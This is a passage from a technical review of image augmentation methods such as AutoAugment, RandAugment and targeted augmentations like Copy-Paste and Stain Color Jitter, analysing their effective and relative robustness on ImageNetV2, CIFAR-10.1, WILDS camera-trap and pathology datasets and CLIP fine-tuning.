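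Seven of the test conditions are natural shifts. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection procedure. ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet. Two more conditions use single video frames, and another two count an answer as correct only if the network is right on every similar frame nearby. ImageNet-A contains web photographs that were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

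Among ordinary models, a line fitted to clean accuracy explains nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2, 95% of it on ObjectNet and 83% on the noisier of the two sets of video frames. Few of the robustness treatments raised a model's accuracy noticeably above these lines. Only training on more data did so on several test sets, and it did not work reliably. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of +2.1 points on ImageNetV2, but a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from another collection had −0.2.

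Taori and colleagues also correlated effective robustness on corrupted images with effective robustness on natural shifts. The correlation was 0.24 for ImageNetV2, about zero for ObjectNet, and 0.61 and 0.52 for the two sets of video frames. They excluded the models they had classed as ordinary, including the AutoAugment and RandAugment networks, so evidence about either policy has to come from the results for the individual networks.

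### EfficientNets with and without a policy

All ten networks are EfficientNets, a family that ranges from the small B0 to the large B7. The table gives results for B1 to B7 in percent or percentage points. "None" means training without either policy. The effective robustness figures are for ImageNetV2, the only natural shift for which Taori and colleagues list them for each model.

| Network | Policy | Clean accuracy | Effective robustness | Accuracy on corruptions |
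|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | none | 77.91 | −0.24 | 47.07 |
| B1 | AutoAugment | 78.72 | −0.07 | 51.19 |
| B2 | none | 78.89 | −0.39 | 50.05 |
| B2 | AutoAugment | 79.78 | +0.17 | 53.50 |
| B3 | none | 80.21 | −0.48 | 53.31 |
| B3 | AutoAugment | 81.05 | +0.17 | 55.50 |
| B4 | none | 82.23 | −0.64 | 57.20 |
| B4 | AutoAugment | 82.55 | +0.17 | 59.59 |
| B5 | none | 83.11 | +0.17 | 60.28 |
| B5 | AutoAugment | 83.63 | +0.25 | 62.30 |
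| B5 | RandAugment | 83.53 | +0.08 | 63.35 |
| B6 | AutoAugment | 84.13 | +0.14 | 63.42 |
| B7 | AutoAugment | 84.33 | +0.32 | 62.77 |
| B7 | RandAugment | 84.73 | +0.11 | 69.12 |

The two policies differ most on B7, where RandAugment is 6.35 points ahead of AutoAugment on corrupted images but has 0.21 points lower effective robustness on ImageNetV2. On B5, RandAugment is 1.05 points ahead on corrupted images and 0.17 points behind in effective robustness. If robustness to corruptions carried over to new photographs, the B7 trained with RandAugment should be well above the line, but it is almost exactly on it.

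RandAugment's higher clean accuracy explains little of its lead on corruptions. Among the networks trained without a policy, each extra point of clean accuracy comes with about 2.5 points on corrupted images. At that rate, RandAugment's 0.4-point advantage in clean accuracy on B7 would account for about one point of the lead. Another point or so comes from a weak result for AutoAugment, whose B7 does worse on corruptions than its smaller B6. The remaining four points may be due to RandAugment's stronger alterations, some of which resemble the test corruptions.

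For sizes B1 to B5, AutoAugment raises accuracy on corrupted images by an average of 2.8 points compared with no policy. It also raises clean accuracy by an average of 0.7 points. A better network of the same family with that gain in clean accuracy would be expected to gain about 1.7 points on corrupted images, which is more than half of AutoAugment's improvement.

In the RandAugment paper, RandAugment led AutoAugment in clean accuracy by 0.6 points on both B5 and B7. In this evaluation of the released networks, it leads by 0.4 points on B7 and trails by 0.1 on B5. This weakens the case that large networks need stronger augmentation than AutoAugment's search could choose.

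### Sampling error, repeated training and the baseline

ImageNetV2 has 10,000 photographs. At an accuracy of about 74%, roughly where the B7 networks stand on it, the standard error is

√(0.74 × 0.26 / 10,000) = 0.0044,

or 0.44 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.9. None of the effective robustness values in the table is that far from zero.

A comparison of two networks is more precise because both classify the same photographs, and only those that exactly one network gets right affect the difference. If these make up 10% of the photographs, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.10 / 10,000), or 0.3 points, and the interval is ±0.6 points. RandAugment's deficits of 0.17 and 0.21 points are well within this interval. The 6.35-point difference on corruptions is far too large to be sampling error.

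The evidence for AutoAugment's advantage over no policy is stronger. Its effective robustness is higher at all five sizes, by 0.17, 0.56, 0.65, 0.81 and 0.08 points. The average difference is 0.45, and two of the five are outside the ±0.6 interval. However, the five comparisons use the same photographs, so they are not independent. Retraining a network can also change its effective robustness by this much. Four ResNet-50s in the collection, all with ordinary training on ImageNet, have effective robustness of −0.77, −0.56, −0.36 and +0.31. AutoAugment may therefore improve ImageNetV2 accuracy slightly more than its clean accuracy predicts, but one trained network per size is too few to establish this.

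AutoAugment does clearly better in relative robustness. It raises accuracy on ImageNetV2 by a little over one point compared with using no policy, which is the sum of the gain that the line predicts and the average of 0.45 points.

The baseline needs some caution because the ten networks trained with a policy are among the ordinary models used to fit it. They influence it most at the upper end, where the three most accurate ordinary models and five of the seven above 83% used AutoAugment or RandAugment. If both policies made networks more robust, they would also raise the line, and the measured effective robustness of these networks would be too low. The effect can only be partial, because the line is also fit to 68 other models. It hardly affects comparisons between policies on the same network, since raising the line lowers both values by about the same amount.

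The study's classification of models is also somewhat arbitrary. It counts AdvProp, which adds adversarial images to AutoAugment training, as a robustness treatment and RandAugment as ordinary training, yet the B7 network scores slightly lower on corruptions with AdvProp (68.9%) than with RandAugment (69.1%). AdvProp's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is +0.66, which is higher than with AutoAugment or RandAugment alone but within the sampling error of a single network.

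### The kind of shift in ImageNetV2

ImageNetV2 is a mild shift, and altering pixels may not be able to address it. Recht and colleagues built three versions from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. The versions differ in how often paid labellers had picked a photograph as an example of its class. In the standard version, labellers picked the average photograph 73% of the time, and the networks' accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. In the second, the average was 85% and accuracy was 3.2 points lower. In the third, made from the photographs picked most often, the average was 93% and accuracy was 2.1 points higher.

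Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how readily people match a photograph to its label. Recht and colleagues did not find out why the photographs people match less readily are harder for networks, but they suggest small objects, photographic filters such as sepia, and unusual poses as possible causes. Colour operations might prepare a network for the filters, but no operation in either policy can show an object from behind.

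Part of the drop may also be an artefact. Later researchers found a statistical bias in how ImageNetV2's photographs were selected, and estimated that correcting for it shrinks the drop to 3.6 points. With so little real shift, an augmentation policy has little room to show effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

### AutoAugment on CIFAR-10.1

AutoAugment's result looked much better in an earlier test on new photographs. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) introduced a new CIFAR-10 test set, now called CIFAR-10.1, with 2,000 images from the same source as the original, a collection of 80 million small pictures sorted by search keyword. They matched the keywords so closely that the new aeroplanes include the same share of stealth bombers as the old ones. A network trained to tell old test images from new ones was right at most 53% of the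 time, barely better than guessing. Even so, a broad range of classifiers lost 4 to 10 points of accuracy on the new set.

Cubuk and colleagues tested their best AutoAugment network, a PyramidNet, on these images. Its error rose 2.9 points, from 1.5% to 4.4%. The error of the previous best network, Shake-Shake with Cutout, rose 4.1 points, from 2.9% to 7.0%, and that of a PyramidNet without AutoAugment rose from 3.1% to 7.7%. Cubuk and colleagues describe AutoAugment's drop in accuracy as significantly smaller than that of other models.

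It should be smaller even if AutoAugment does nothing for robustness, because more accurate networks generally lose less on CIFAR-10.1. In their 2019 paper, Recht and colleagues fitted the line

accuracy on the new images = 1.69 × accuracy on the old images − 72.7.

With a slope this steep, the expected drop shrinks as clean accuracy rises, from about 8.5 points at 93% to 4.8 at 98.4%. The AutoAugment network had 98.4% clean accuracy in the evaluation, so the line predicts 93.6% on the new images. It reached 95.5% (95% interval: 94.5% to 96.4%). That would be an effective robustness of +1.9 points, more than sampling error alone would explain.

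But Shake-Shake with Cutout, which did not use AutoAugment, is also 1.6 points above the line. The likely reason is that a straight line fits poorly near the top of the scale. The fitted line predicts only 96.3% accuracy on the new images for a network that makes no mistakes on the old ones. Recht and colleagues found that a line fit their ImageNet results better on a *probit* scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), the point that has a fraction a of the area under a standard normal curve to its left. Like the logit transformation, it stretches the ends of the scale.

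The last column of the table applies this scale to CIFAR-10. Its predictions come from a line through the six networks without AutoAugment in Recht and colleagues' main results. These networks range from an old-fashioned classifier with 85.6% clean accuracy to Shake-Shake. All figures are in percent.

| Network | Old images | New images | Straight-line prediction | Probit prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
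| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| PyramidNet | 96.9 | 92.3 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 | 91.4 | 92.6 |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 93.6 | 95.5 |

On the probit scale, AutoAugment's network scores exactly what its clean accuracy predicts, so there is no sign of effective robustness. A small effect in either direction remains possible, because six networks are few for fitting a line and each result on 2,000 images is uncertain by about a point. Relative robustness is large. Compared with the PyramidNet without AutoAugment, accuracy was 3.2 points higher on the new images and 1.5 points higher on the old ones.

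Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why such lines appear. Suppose that every image has a difficulty d, that difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that a network with skill s classifies an image correctly with probability Φ(s − d). The network's accuracy on the whole set is then

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

A new test set changes μ and σ but not s. On the probit scale, accuracy on each set is a linear function of s, so accuracy on one set is also a linear function of accuracy on the other. In this model, a policy that only raises a network's general skill moves it up along the line. To rise above the line, a network has to get better at the particular things that make the new images difficult. Recht and colleagues present the model as an illustration and do not claim that it is the true explanation. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021)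 reports similar lines for satellite images, wildlife photographs and other remakes of CIFAR-10.

### Augmentation as extra data

Augmentation may not improve effective robustness because it acts like adding training images from the same source. Taori and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of training data by training ResNet-50 on subsets ranging from 1/2 to 1/32 of ImageNet. Larger subsets gave higher accuracy on both the original test images and ImageNetV2, but effective robustness did not change. Reducing the number of classes did not change it either.

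*How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) measures the benefit of augmentation in numbers of images. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 with an augmentation on a fixed set of images, then trained reference networks without augmentation on datasets of various sizes. The *exchange rate* is the amount of real data a reference network needs to reach the same accuracy. For example, if augmented training on 48,000 images did as well as plain training on 96,000, the augmentation would be worth another 48,000 images.

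Many of these values are extrapolated from a power law fitted to the reference networks. The CIFAR-100 experiments applied augmentation to 48,000 of the 50,000 training images, so any augmentation worth more than 2,000 extra images falls outside the measured range. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, some augmentations gave higher accuracy than the fitted curve reaches with any amount of real data.

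Augmentation would then do something that more images from the same source cannot, at least for this network. That conclusion assumes the curve holds far beyond the data, and the exchange rates measure only clean accuracy. They are compatible with the results on ImageNetV2, because an augmentation can raise clean accuracy as much as a great deal of extra data would, or more than any amount could, and still give no special protection against a distribution shift.

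### The dispute over synthetic and natural robustness

In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues used four new test sets to dispute Taori and colleagues' finding that methods for improving robustness rarely help on natural shifts. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Real Blurry Images has 1,000 blurry photographs from the web. StreetView StoreFronts has images of shop fronts that differ from the training images in country, year or camera, and DeepFashion Remixed varies the size, visibility and viewpoint of clothes.

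Hendrycks and colleagues did not test AutoAugment or RandAugment. The most similar method they tested is AugMix, which shares many operations with AutoAugment, such as posterize, solarize and shifts. They also introduced DeepAugment, which uses another neural network to distort images. The table gives accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50, with some of the figures taken from their supplement.

| Test images | Standard | AugMix | DeepAugment |
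|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, the 200 classes in ImageNet-R | 92.1 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.1 | 41.1 | 42.2 |
| Real Blurry Images | 41.3 | 45.6 | 45.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.2 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| StoreFronts, same conditions as in training | 72.8 | 73.4 | 69.5 |
| StoreFronts, older camera | 71.4 | 72.0 | 68.8 |
| StoreFronts, France | 43.3 | 44.6 | 40.9 |

AugMix raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 5.0 points but added only 0.8 on ordinary photographs of the same classes. Using both methods together brought ImageNet-R accuracy to 46.8%, although clean accuracy was no higher than with standard augmentation. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images brought ImageNet-R accuracy to only 37.2%. The gains on blurry photographs are similar but less certain, because they were measured on 1,000 images.

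On shop fronts, AugMix raised accuracy by 0.6 points under the training conditions, 0.6 with the older camera and 1.3 in France, where accuracy was about 30 points lower with every method. DeepAugment did worse than standard augmentation in all three tests. On clothes, AugMix raised mean average precision by 2.2 points under shift and 2.8 without it, so those results give no evidence of effective robustness.

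The two groups disagree more about how to summarize the measurements than about the measurements themselves. Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their collection and found that a ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix has an effective robustness of +10.2 points on it, but −0.1 on ImageNetV2. Among models with robustness treatments other than adversarial training, effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNet-R had a correlation of 0.76. Corruption tests therefore partly predict robustness on natural images, but only when those images differ from ordinary photographs in certain ways.

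Ordinary networks rely heavily on texture, which cartoons lack and blur removes. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that varied augmentation helps by teaching networks to rely on it less. French shop fronts differ from Mexican and American ones in architecture and design, and no alteration of the Mexican or American images reproduces those differences. This agrees with Mintun and colleagues' finding that an augmentation helps when its output resembles the test images.

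A few of Taori and colleagues' own results on video frames show the same pattern. On one of the two sets, training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images gave an effective robustness of +5.4 points and a relative robustness of +6.3, while training on greyscale images gave +6.9 and +1.8. Neither method consistently helped on the other natural shifts.

By this reasoning, RandAugment should help with drawings and blurry photographs more than its clean accuracy predicts, because it also distorts colour and surface detail. The large gain on corrupted images for the B7 trained with RandAugment makes this more plausible. It is still a prediction, because Taori and colleagues list no ImageNet-R result for the RandAugment networks and Hendrycks and colleagues did not train any.

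### RandAugment on generated images

Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, tested RandAugment on a third kind of shift, created with a generative model rather than by damaging test images or collecting new ones. The model is a network that turns a long list of random numbers into a picture. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and nearby points give similar pictures. In one experiment, the training images came from one half of a sphere in this space, and the test images came from a region extending past the edge of that half. A larger angle past the edge makes the shift stronger. The pictures resemble CIFAR-10 or small ImageNet photographs, and people can hardly see the shift.

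Classifiers lost accuracy steadily as the shift grew. Training with RandAugment at its default settings raised the initial accuracy of every network tested and slowed the decline, but accuracy still fell by around 10% under shift. Doubling the number of training images from the same region had almost no effect on the decline. Friedman and Chowers suggest that augmentation widens the range of images a network is trained on, so a given shift takes test images less far outside that range.

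Networks with higher clean accuracy may decline more slowly in any case, so a slower decline alone does not establish effective robustness. Friedman and Chowers plotted the rate of decline against accuracy but did not fit a baseline to ordinary networks. Their result is still more favourable to RandAugment than the one on ImageNetV2. The generative model varies the whole appearance of a picture, including its colours and the position of the object, both of which RandAugment also varies.

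## RandAugment on images from new cameras and new hospitals

Many users of image classifiers face a larger distribution shift than the one in ImageNetV2. For example, ecologists may put up a camera in another valley, or a hospital may buy software trained on slides from elsewhere. *WILDS* (2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts of this kind, and several research groups have tested RandAugment on two of them.

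### iWildCam and Camelyon17

iWildCam consists of photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that heat or motion sets off. The task is to name the animal in the picture. There are 182 possible answers, including "empty". The training set has 129,809 photographs from 243 cameras, and more than a third of them are empty. The test photographs come from 48 other cameras, with different light, vegetation and camera angles and a different mix of animals.

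A camera trap stays in one place, so all its pictures have nearly the same background. If most of the zebras in the training set walked past one camera, a network can learn to associate the fallen tree in front of that camera with zebras. That association works on new pictures from the same camera but fails on pictures from other cameras.

The usual score on iWildCam is macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all species, so rare species count as much as common ones. The F1 score for a species is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the network's identifications of that species that are correct and R is the share of that species' photographs that the network identifies correctly.

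Camelyon17 has 455,954 square patches, each 96 pixels wide, from slides of lymph nodes at five hospitals. The task is to decide whether a patch contains tumour tissue. Three hospitals supply patches for training, a fourth for choosing settings, and the fifth for the final test. Half the patches have tumours, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Laboratories dye the tissue bluish purple with haematoxylin and pink with eosin, and the resulting colours differ between hospitals. *WILDS* cites earlier evidence that staining is the main difference between hospitals in similar datasets.

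### RandAugment against targeted augmentation

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, compared RandAugment and other generic augmentations with targeted augmentations designed for each dataset. A targeted augmentation randomizes only the misleading features that differ between cameras or hospitals.

On iWildCam, the targeted augmentation is Copy-Paste. It cuts the animal out of its photograph, using outlines drawn by another network, and pastes it onto an empty photograph. The empty photograph must come from a training camera that has also recorded that species, so an elephant can be pasted into another savannah but not into a Guatemalan forest.

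On Camelyon17, they used Stain Color Jitter, a method from earlier work on tissue slides. Dyes absorb light, so the negative logarithm of a pixel's brightness indicates how much dye is there. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents a logarithm of zero, the program computes

S = −log(x) · M⁻¹,

where x is the pixel's red, green and blue values and the matrix M describes how strongly each dye absorbs each colour. S then holds the amounts of dye. The program multiplies them by a random factor close to 1, adds a small random number, and converts the result back to a colour. The shapes of the cells stay the same.

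The table gives macro F1 for iWildCam and accuracy for Camelyon17, both in percent. "Known" means new pictures from the training cameras or hospitals, so those columns correspond to clean accuracy.

| Augmentation | iWildCam, known cameras | iWildCam, new cameras | Camelyon17, known hospitals | Camelyon17, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | 30.2 | 89.3 | 65.2 |
| RandAugment | 48.9 | 33.3 | 94.9 | 75.3 |
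| Cutout | 47.9 | 32.6 | not listed | not listed |
| Mixup | 45.5 | 28.9 | 86.9 | 69.4 |
| CutMix | 45.2 | 28.4 | 84.7 | 60.9 |
| Copy-Paste | 50.2 | 36.5 | – | – |
| Stain Color Jitter | – | – | 96.7 | 90.5 |

The iWildCam scores are averages of five runs, with standard errors of 0.2 to 0.7 points. The Camelyon17 scores are averages of 20 runs because its results vary widely between runs. Even so, the standard error on the new hospital is 2.6 points without augmentation and 1.7 with RandAugment.

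RandAugment was the best untargeted method on both datasets. Its relative robustness is +3.1 points on iWildCam and +10.1 on Camelyon17. Copy-Paste beats it by 3.2 points on iWildCam, and Stain Color Jitter beats it by 15.2 on Camelyon17, so RandAugment achieves about half of the targeted gain on new cameras and two fifths on the new hospital. It might do somewhat better with more tuning, because Gao and colleagues tried one and two operations per image but did not search over the magnitude.

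### Along the line on iWildCam

Gao and colleagues plotted their results against the line that *Accuracy on the Line* had fitted to iWildCam scores. Copy-Paste moved the network above the line, while the generic augmentations, including RandAugment, moved it along the line. RandAugment's effective robustness is therefore close to zero, as on ImageNetV2, although the shift in iWildCam is much larger.

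The comparison also includes methods that train a network to represent pictures from all cameras in the same way. One of them, DeepCORAL, scored 42.4% on known cameras and 30.3% on new ones. That puts it above the line, but a network trained without augmentation does equally well on new cameras and 4.1 points better on known ones. For someone with a new camera, RandAugment is a better choice than DeepCORAL, even though it lacks effective robustness.

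Camelyon17 has no such line, and accuracy on known hospitals is a poor guide to accuracy on the new one. DeepCORAL reached 92.3% on known hospitals, 3.0 points more than plain training, but 62.3% on the new one, 2.9 points less. RandAugment raised accuracy by 5.6 points on known hospitals and 10.1 on the new one, but its effective robustness on this dataset is unknown because there is no line to compare against.

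### An earlier test with the same datasets

In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) had already trained networks with and without augmentation. They mainly studied unlabelled images, which they added to eight of the WILDS datasets. For image classification, they combined mirroring, RandAugment with two operations, and Cutout. Their version of RandAugment draws each magnitude at random, as TrivialAugment does.

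The third dataset in the table, FMoW, contains satellite pictures of buildings and land. Networks train on pictures from before 2013, and their score is their accuracy on pictures from 2016 and later in the region of the world where that accuracy is lowest. The figures are percentages, with standard deviations between runs.

| Dataset and score | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
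| iWildCam, new cameras | 30.6 ± 1.1 | 32.2 ± 1.2 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 70.8 ± 7.2 | 82.0 ± 7.4 |
| FMoW, later years, worst region | 33.7 ± 1.5 | 34.8 ± 1.5 |

The gain of 11.2 points on Camelyon17 is close to the 10.1 that Gao and colleagues later found. But with standard deviations above 7, a single run with augmentation could easily do worse than a single run without it. On iWildCam, the gain is only half as large as theirs. Gao and colleagues left between a tenth and a half of the training images unaltered, tuning the exact share, and found that this helped. This may explain part of the difference. The gain on FMoW is within the noise. On a fourth dataset, where a network estimates wealth from satellite images with seven colour channels, simpler augmentations had no effect.

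On iWildCam, none of the six methods that used unlabelled photographs improved on the network with augmentation alone. When Sagawa and colleagues instead trained on the true labels of these extra photographs, which come from 3,215 more cameras, the score on new cameras rose from 32.2% to 44.0%. The score on known cameras rose less, from 47.0% to 54.6%. There are about four times as many extra photographs as there are in the original labelled dataset, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from more places and how much from more pictures. But the improvement is much larger than any that augmentation has achieved with the same network.

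### Four kinds of feature

Gao and colleagues offer a theory of why images from more places matter and why generic augmentation can't replace them. They call each camera or hospital a domain and sort image features by whether they vary between domains and whether they help predict the label across all domains, including those absent from training.

| | Predicts the label | Does not predict the label |
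|---|---|---|
| Varies between domains | habitat; signs of how advanced the cancers are | trees in the background; stain colour |
| Does not vary between domains | the animal itself | which way the animal faces |

In the theory, a generic augmentation alters only the features in the bottom right cell, and a targeted augmentation alters only those in the top right. A domain-invariant augmentation alters everything in the top row, so it also destroys the information about habitat. Habitat is useful because many animals in camera-trap photographs are blurred, distant or half hidden.

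The features in the top right cell mislead a network only because it was trained on few domains. Stain colour is unrelated to tumours across all hospitals in the world, but in three hospitals the average colour of tumour patches can differ from that of normal patches by chance. Gao and colleagues found such differences in the training set, and adding more patches from the same three hospitals would not remove them.

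### Theorem 1

To make this precise, Gao and colleagues study a linear model that predicts a number y. Each domain d has a list of attributes μ(d), drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². Every image from that domain shows the attributes with added noise of variance σ². The value to predict is

y = β_obj · x_obj + β_robust · μ_robust(d) + noise,

where x_obj stands for the object itself and μ_robust(d) for the attributes that predict the label, such as habitat. The remaining attributes have no effect on y. Risk means the expected squared error on new domains, and excess risk is the amount by which a model's risk exceeds that of the best possible linear model.

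Theorem 1 applies when the model has unlimited images from each of D training domains, and D is smaller than p_dom, the number of features that vary between domains. Without augmentation,

expected excess risk ≥ [τ²γ²‖β_robust‖² / (1 + γ²)] × (1 − D/p_dom).

Here γ² = τ²/σ² is the ratio of the variation between domains to the variation within them, and ‖β_robust‖² is the sum of the squared weights in β_robust. The expectation is over the random choice of training domains.

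Take γ² = 10 and 505 varying features, of which 5 predict the label and 500 do not. With 50 training domains, the bound is

(10/11) × (1 − 50/505) × τ²‖β_robust‖² = 0.909 × 0.901 × τ²‖β_robust‖² ≈ 0.82 τ²‖β_robust‖².

A model that ignores all features that vary between domains has an excess risk of 0.91 in the same units. With 50 cameras, an unaugmented model can therefore gain at most a tenth of what habitat could contribute. The lower bound on its excess risk falls to 0.46 with 250 cameras and reaches zero with 505.

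The factor (1 − D/p_dom) is the average share of the true weights' squared length that lies in directions the training data don't cover. The attributes of 50 domains are 50 points in a space of 505 dimensions, so there are at least 455 directions in which the data contain no information about how the attributes affect y. The fitted model gives these directions no weight. The true weights point in no special direction relative to the randomly chosen domains, so the average share is 455/505.

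A targeted augmentation randomizes the 500 misleading features, and the model stops using them. That leaves five features to learn from 50 domains, which is much easier. Gao and colleagues prove that the excess risk then shrinks roughly as (log D)/D. With the numbers above, their proof that targeted augmentation beats plain training covers only the range from about 240 to 311 domains, but in simulations with the same numbers they found a large advantage outside that range too.

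### Why generic augmentation helps when images are few

Generic augmentation has the same lower bound as no augmentation. With unlimited images from each domain, the model already gives no weight to the direction an animal faces. Randomizing that direction doesn't change how the varying features relate to the label, so the fitted weights for those features stay the same.

Real datasets are finite, so a model can memorize individual images by their irrelevant details. Gao and colleagues simulated this with 500 such details per example. Generic augmentation made no difference with 100,000 examples, but with 5,000 it reduced the error on both known and new domains, because the model could no longer use the details to memorize examples. Targeted augmentation was still much better unless there were at least 1,000 domains.

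This matches RandAugment's results on iWildCam, where it improved scores on both known and new cameras. The theory can't be used to predict actual scores, though, because a deep network is not linear and nobody knows how many features vary between cameras.

The part of the theory about habitat has more direct support. When Copy-Paste could use an empty photograph from any training camera, the score on new cameras fell from 36.5% to 34.7%. Restricting it to cameras in the same country gave 36.7%, practically the same as the original rule. Even the version that ignores habitat beat RandAugment by 1.4 points on new cameras, although it scored 1.8 points lower on known ones, so changing the background helped specifically with new cameras.

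### RandAugment and stain colour

The theory assumes that generic augmentation does not change the features that vary between domains. Gao and colleagues claim only that this is often true, and their example is mirroring. The assumption describes RandAugment on tissue slides poorly, because seven of its 14 operations change colour or tone, even without counting *sharpness*. If the program draws two operations, three quarters of the training patches get at least one of the seven. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021), which also used RandAugment on Camelyon17, lists ten colour-based operations in its version. Sagawa and colleagues note that the colour changes in their augmentation simulate differences in staining between hospitals.

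Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*. They trained networks to tell two groups of images apart, such as tumour patches from one hospital and those from another. A high error rate means that the augmentation has hidden the difference between the groups. The table gives average error rates in percent.

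| Dataset and augmentation | Same label, different domains | Different labels, same domain | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, none | 1.5 | 18.9 | 0.2 |
| Camelyon17, RandAugment | 18.1 | 18.6 | 11.4 |
| Camelyon17, Stain Color Jitter | 2.9 | 11.6 | 0.4 |
| iWildCam, none | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| iWildCam, RandAugment | 22.4 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| iWildCam, Copy-Paste | 25.4 | 3.1 | 6.3 |

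Without augmentation, a network can nearly always tell which hospital a patch came from. RandAugment raises the error on this task from 1.5% to 18.1%, while tumours remain exactly as hard to tell from normal tissue as before. It therefore hides much of what distinguishes the hospitals, contrary to the assumption that it does not. On iWildCam, RandAugment also makes cameras harder to tell apart, but it raises the error in distinguishing species at the same camera from 0.8% to 12.5%. Part of the effect on cameras therefore occurs because the altered photographs are harder to classify in any respect. Copy-Paste makes cameras slightly harder to tell apart than RandAugment does, and it raises the species error much less.

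RandAugment's 10-point gain on images from the new hospital probably has two causes. RandAugment discourages memorizing, as the theory allows, and it makes stain colour a less reliable cue, as a targeted augmentation would. No published experiment with these scores shows how much of the gain comes from each.

The measurements raise a difficulty for the targeted method too. Stain Color Jitter hardly hides the hospital at all, yet it leads to far better accuracy there than RandAugment. Hiding the hospital is evidently not necessary. Hospitals may differ in many ways that reveal where a patch came from without misleading a network about tumours, and it may be enough to remove the one misleading cue. RandAugment is also imprecise about that cue, because none of its operations changes the amount of one dye independently of the other. (Automatic policies tuned for tissue slides often use operations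 that do.)

Wang and colleagues argue that accuracy on new domains depends on the ratios of the first two columns of error rates to the third. Their Camelyon17 results contradict this. Training without augmentation gives higher values of both ratios than RandAugment or Stain Color Jitter, but the lowest accuracy of the three. Because some error rates are as low as 0.2%, tiny changes in them greatly change the ratios.

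### Pretraining on unlabelled slides

A network can also adapt to new stains by learning from unlabelled slides. Sagawa and colleagues tested SwAV, which trains a network to give similar representations to different altered versions of the same image. The alterations are generic (crops, mirroring, colour changes, conversion to grey and blur). Adding this pretraining on patches from the test hospital before ordinary training with RandAugment and Cutout raised accuracy there from 82.0% to 91.4% and reduced the spread between runs from 7.4 points to 2.0. Generic alterations can therefore handle staining very well when the network has access to images from the new hospital.

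The same method failed on iWildCam, where it scored 29.0% against 32.2% for augmentation alone. It used unlabelled photographs from other cameras because none were available from the test cameras. Qu and Xie (2024), in *Connect Later*, also found only a small gain from pretraining on this dataset, from 30.4% to 31.2%. They suggest that generic alterations connect images from different hospitals better than images from different cameras, since a crop or a colour change can make two slides look alike but can't make a savannah look like a forest. They pretrain with generic alterations and then train on the labelled images with Copy-Paste or Stain Color Jitter. This beat the best previous results for the same types of network by 0.9 points on iWildCam and 1.1 on Camelyon17.

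### A newer comparison with RandAugment

Copy-Paste needs outlines of the animals, and Stain Color Jitter needs knowledge of dyes. Wang and colleagues wanted an augmentation that needs neither. Their method splits an image into wave patterns, each with a strength and a position. The strengths mostly determine the image's overall look, and the positions determine its shapes. The method mixes some of the strengths with those of an image from another domain, keeps the original positions, and then blends in a little of the other image itself.

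They compared this with RandAugment on iWildCam, Camelyon17 and Galaxy10, a set of galaxy images with different telescopes for training and test. The last column gives results for a network with the same pretraining as theirs but no augmentation during the final training. The figures are macro F1 or accuracy on the new domain, in percent.

| Dataset | RandAugment | Wang and colleagues' method | Pretraining only |
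|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 33.3 | 36.3 | 31.2 |
| Camelyon17 | 75.5 | 96.3 | 91.4 |
| Galaxy10 | 53.2 | 62.3 | 49.5 |

The lead of almost 21 points on Camelyon17 is weak evidence that the new augmentation is better than RandAugment, because the RandAugment network did not have the same pretraining. Pretraining alone scores 16 points above RandAugment, and the new augmentation adds 4.9. iWildCam gives a better comparison, since pretraining alone scores below RandAugment there and the new augmentation adds 5.1 points. The result is about level with the 36.5% that Gao and colleagues obtained with Copy-Paste, but the new method used no outlines of animals. On Galaxy10 the method also had the advantage of mixing unlabelled images from the test telescope into the training images.

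### Fine-tuning CLIP

Augmentation of any kind helps less with much larger pretrained networks. Gao and colleagues repeated their experiments with OpenAI's CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions from the internet. They fine-tuned it, meaning they continued its training on the labelled images of each dataset. The table gives scores in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Known domains, no augmentation | Known domains, targeted | New domains, no augmentation | New domains, targeted |
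|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 55.6 | 56.6 | 43.5 | 45.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 96.0 | 97.1 |

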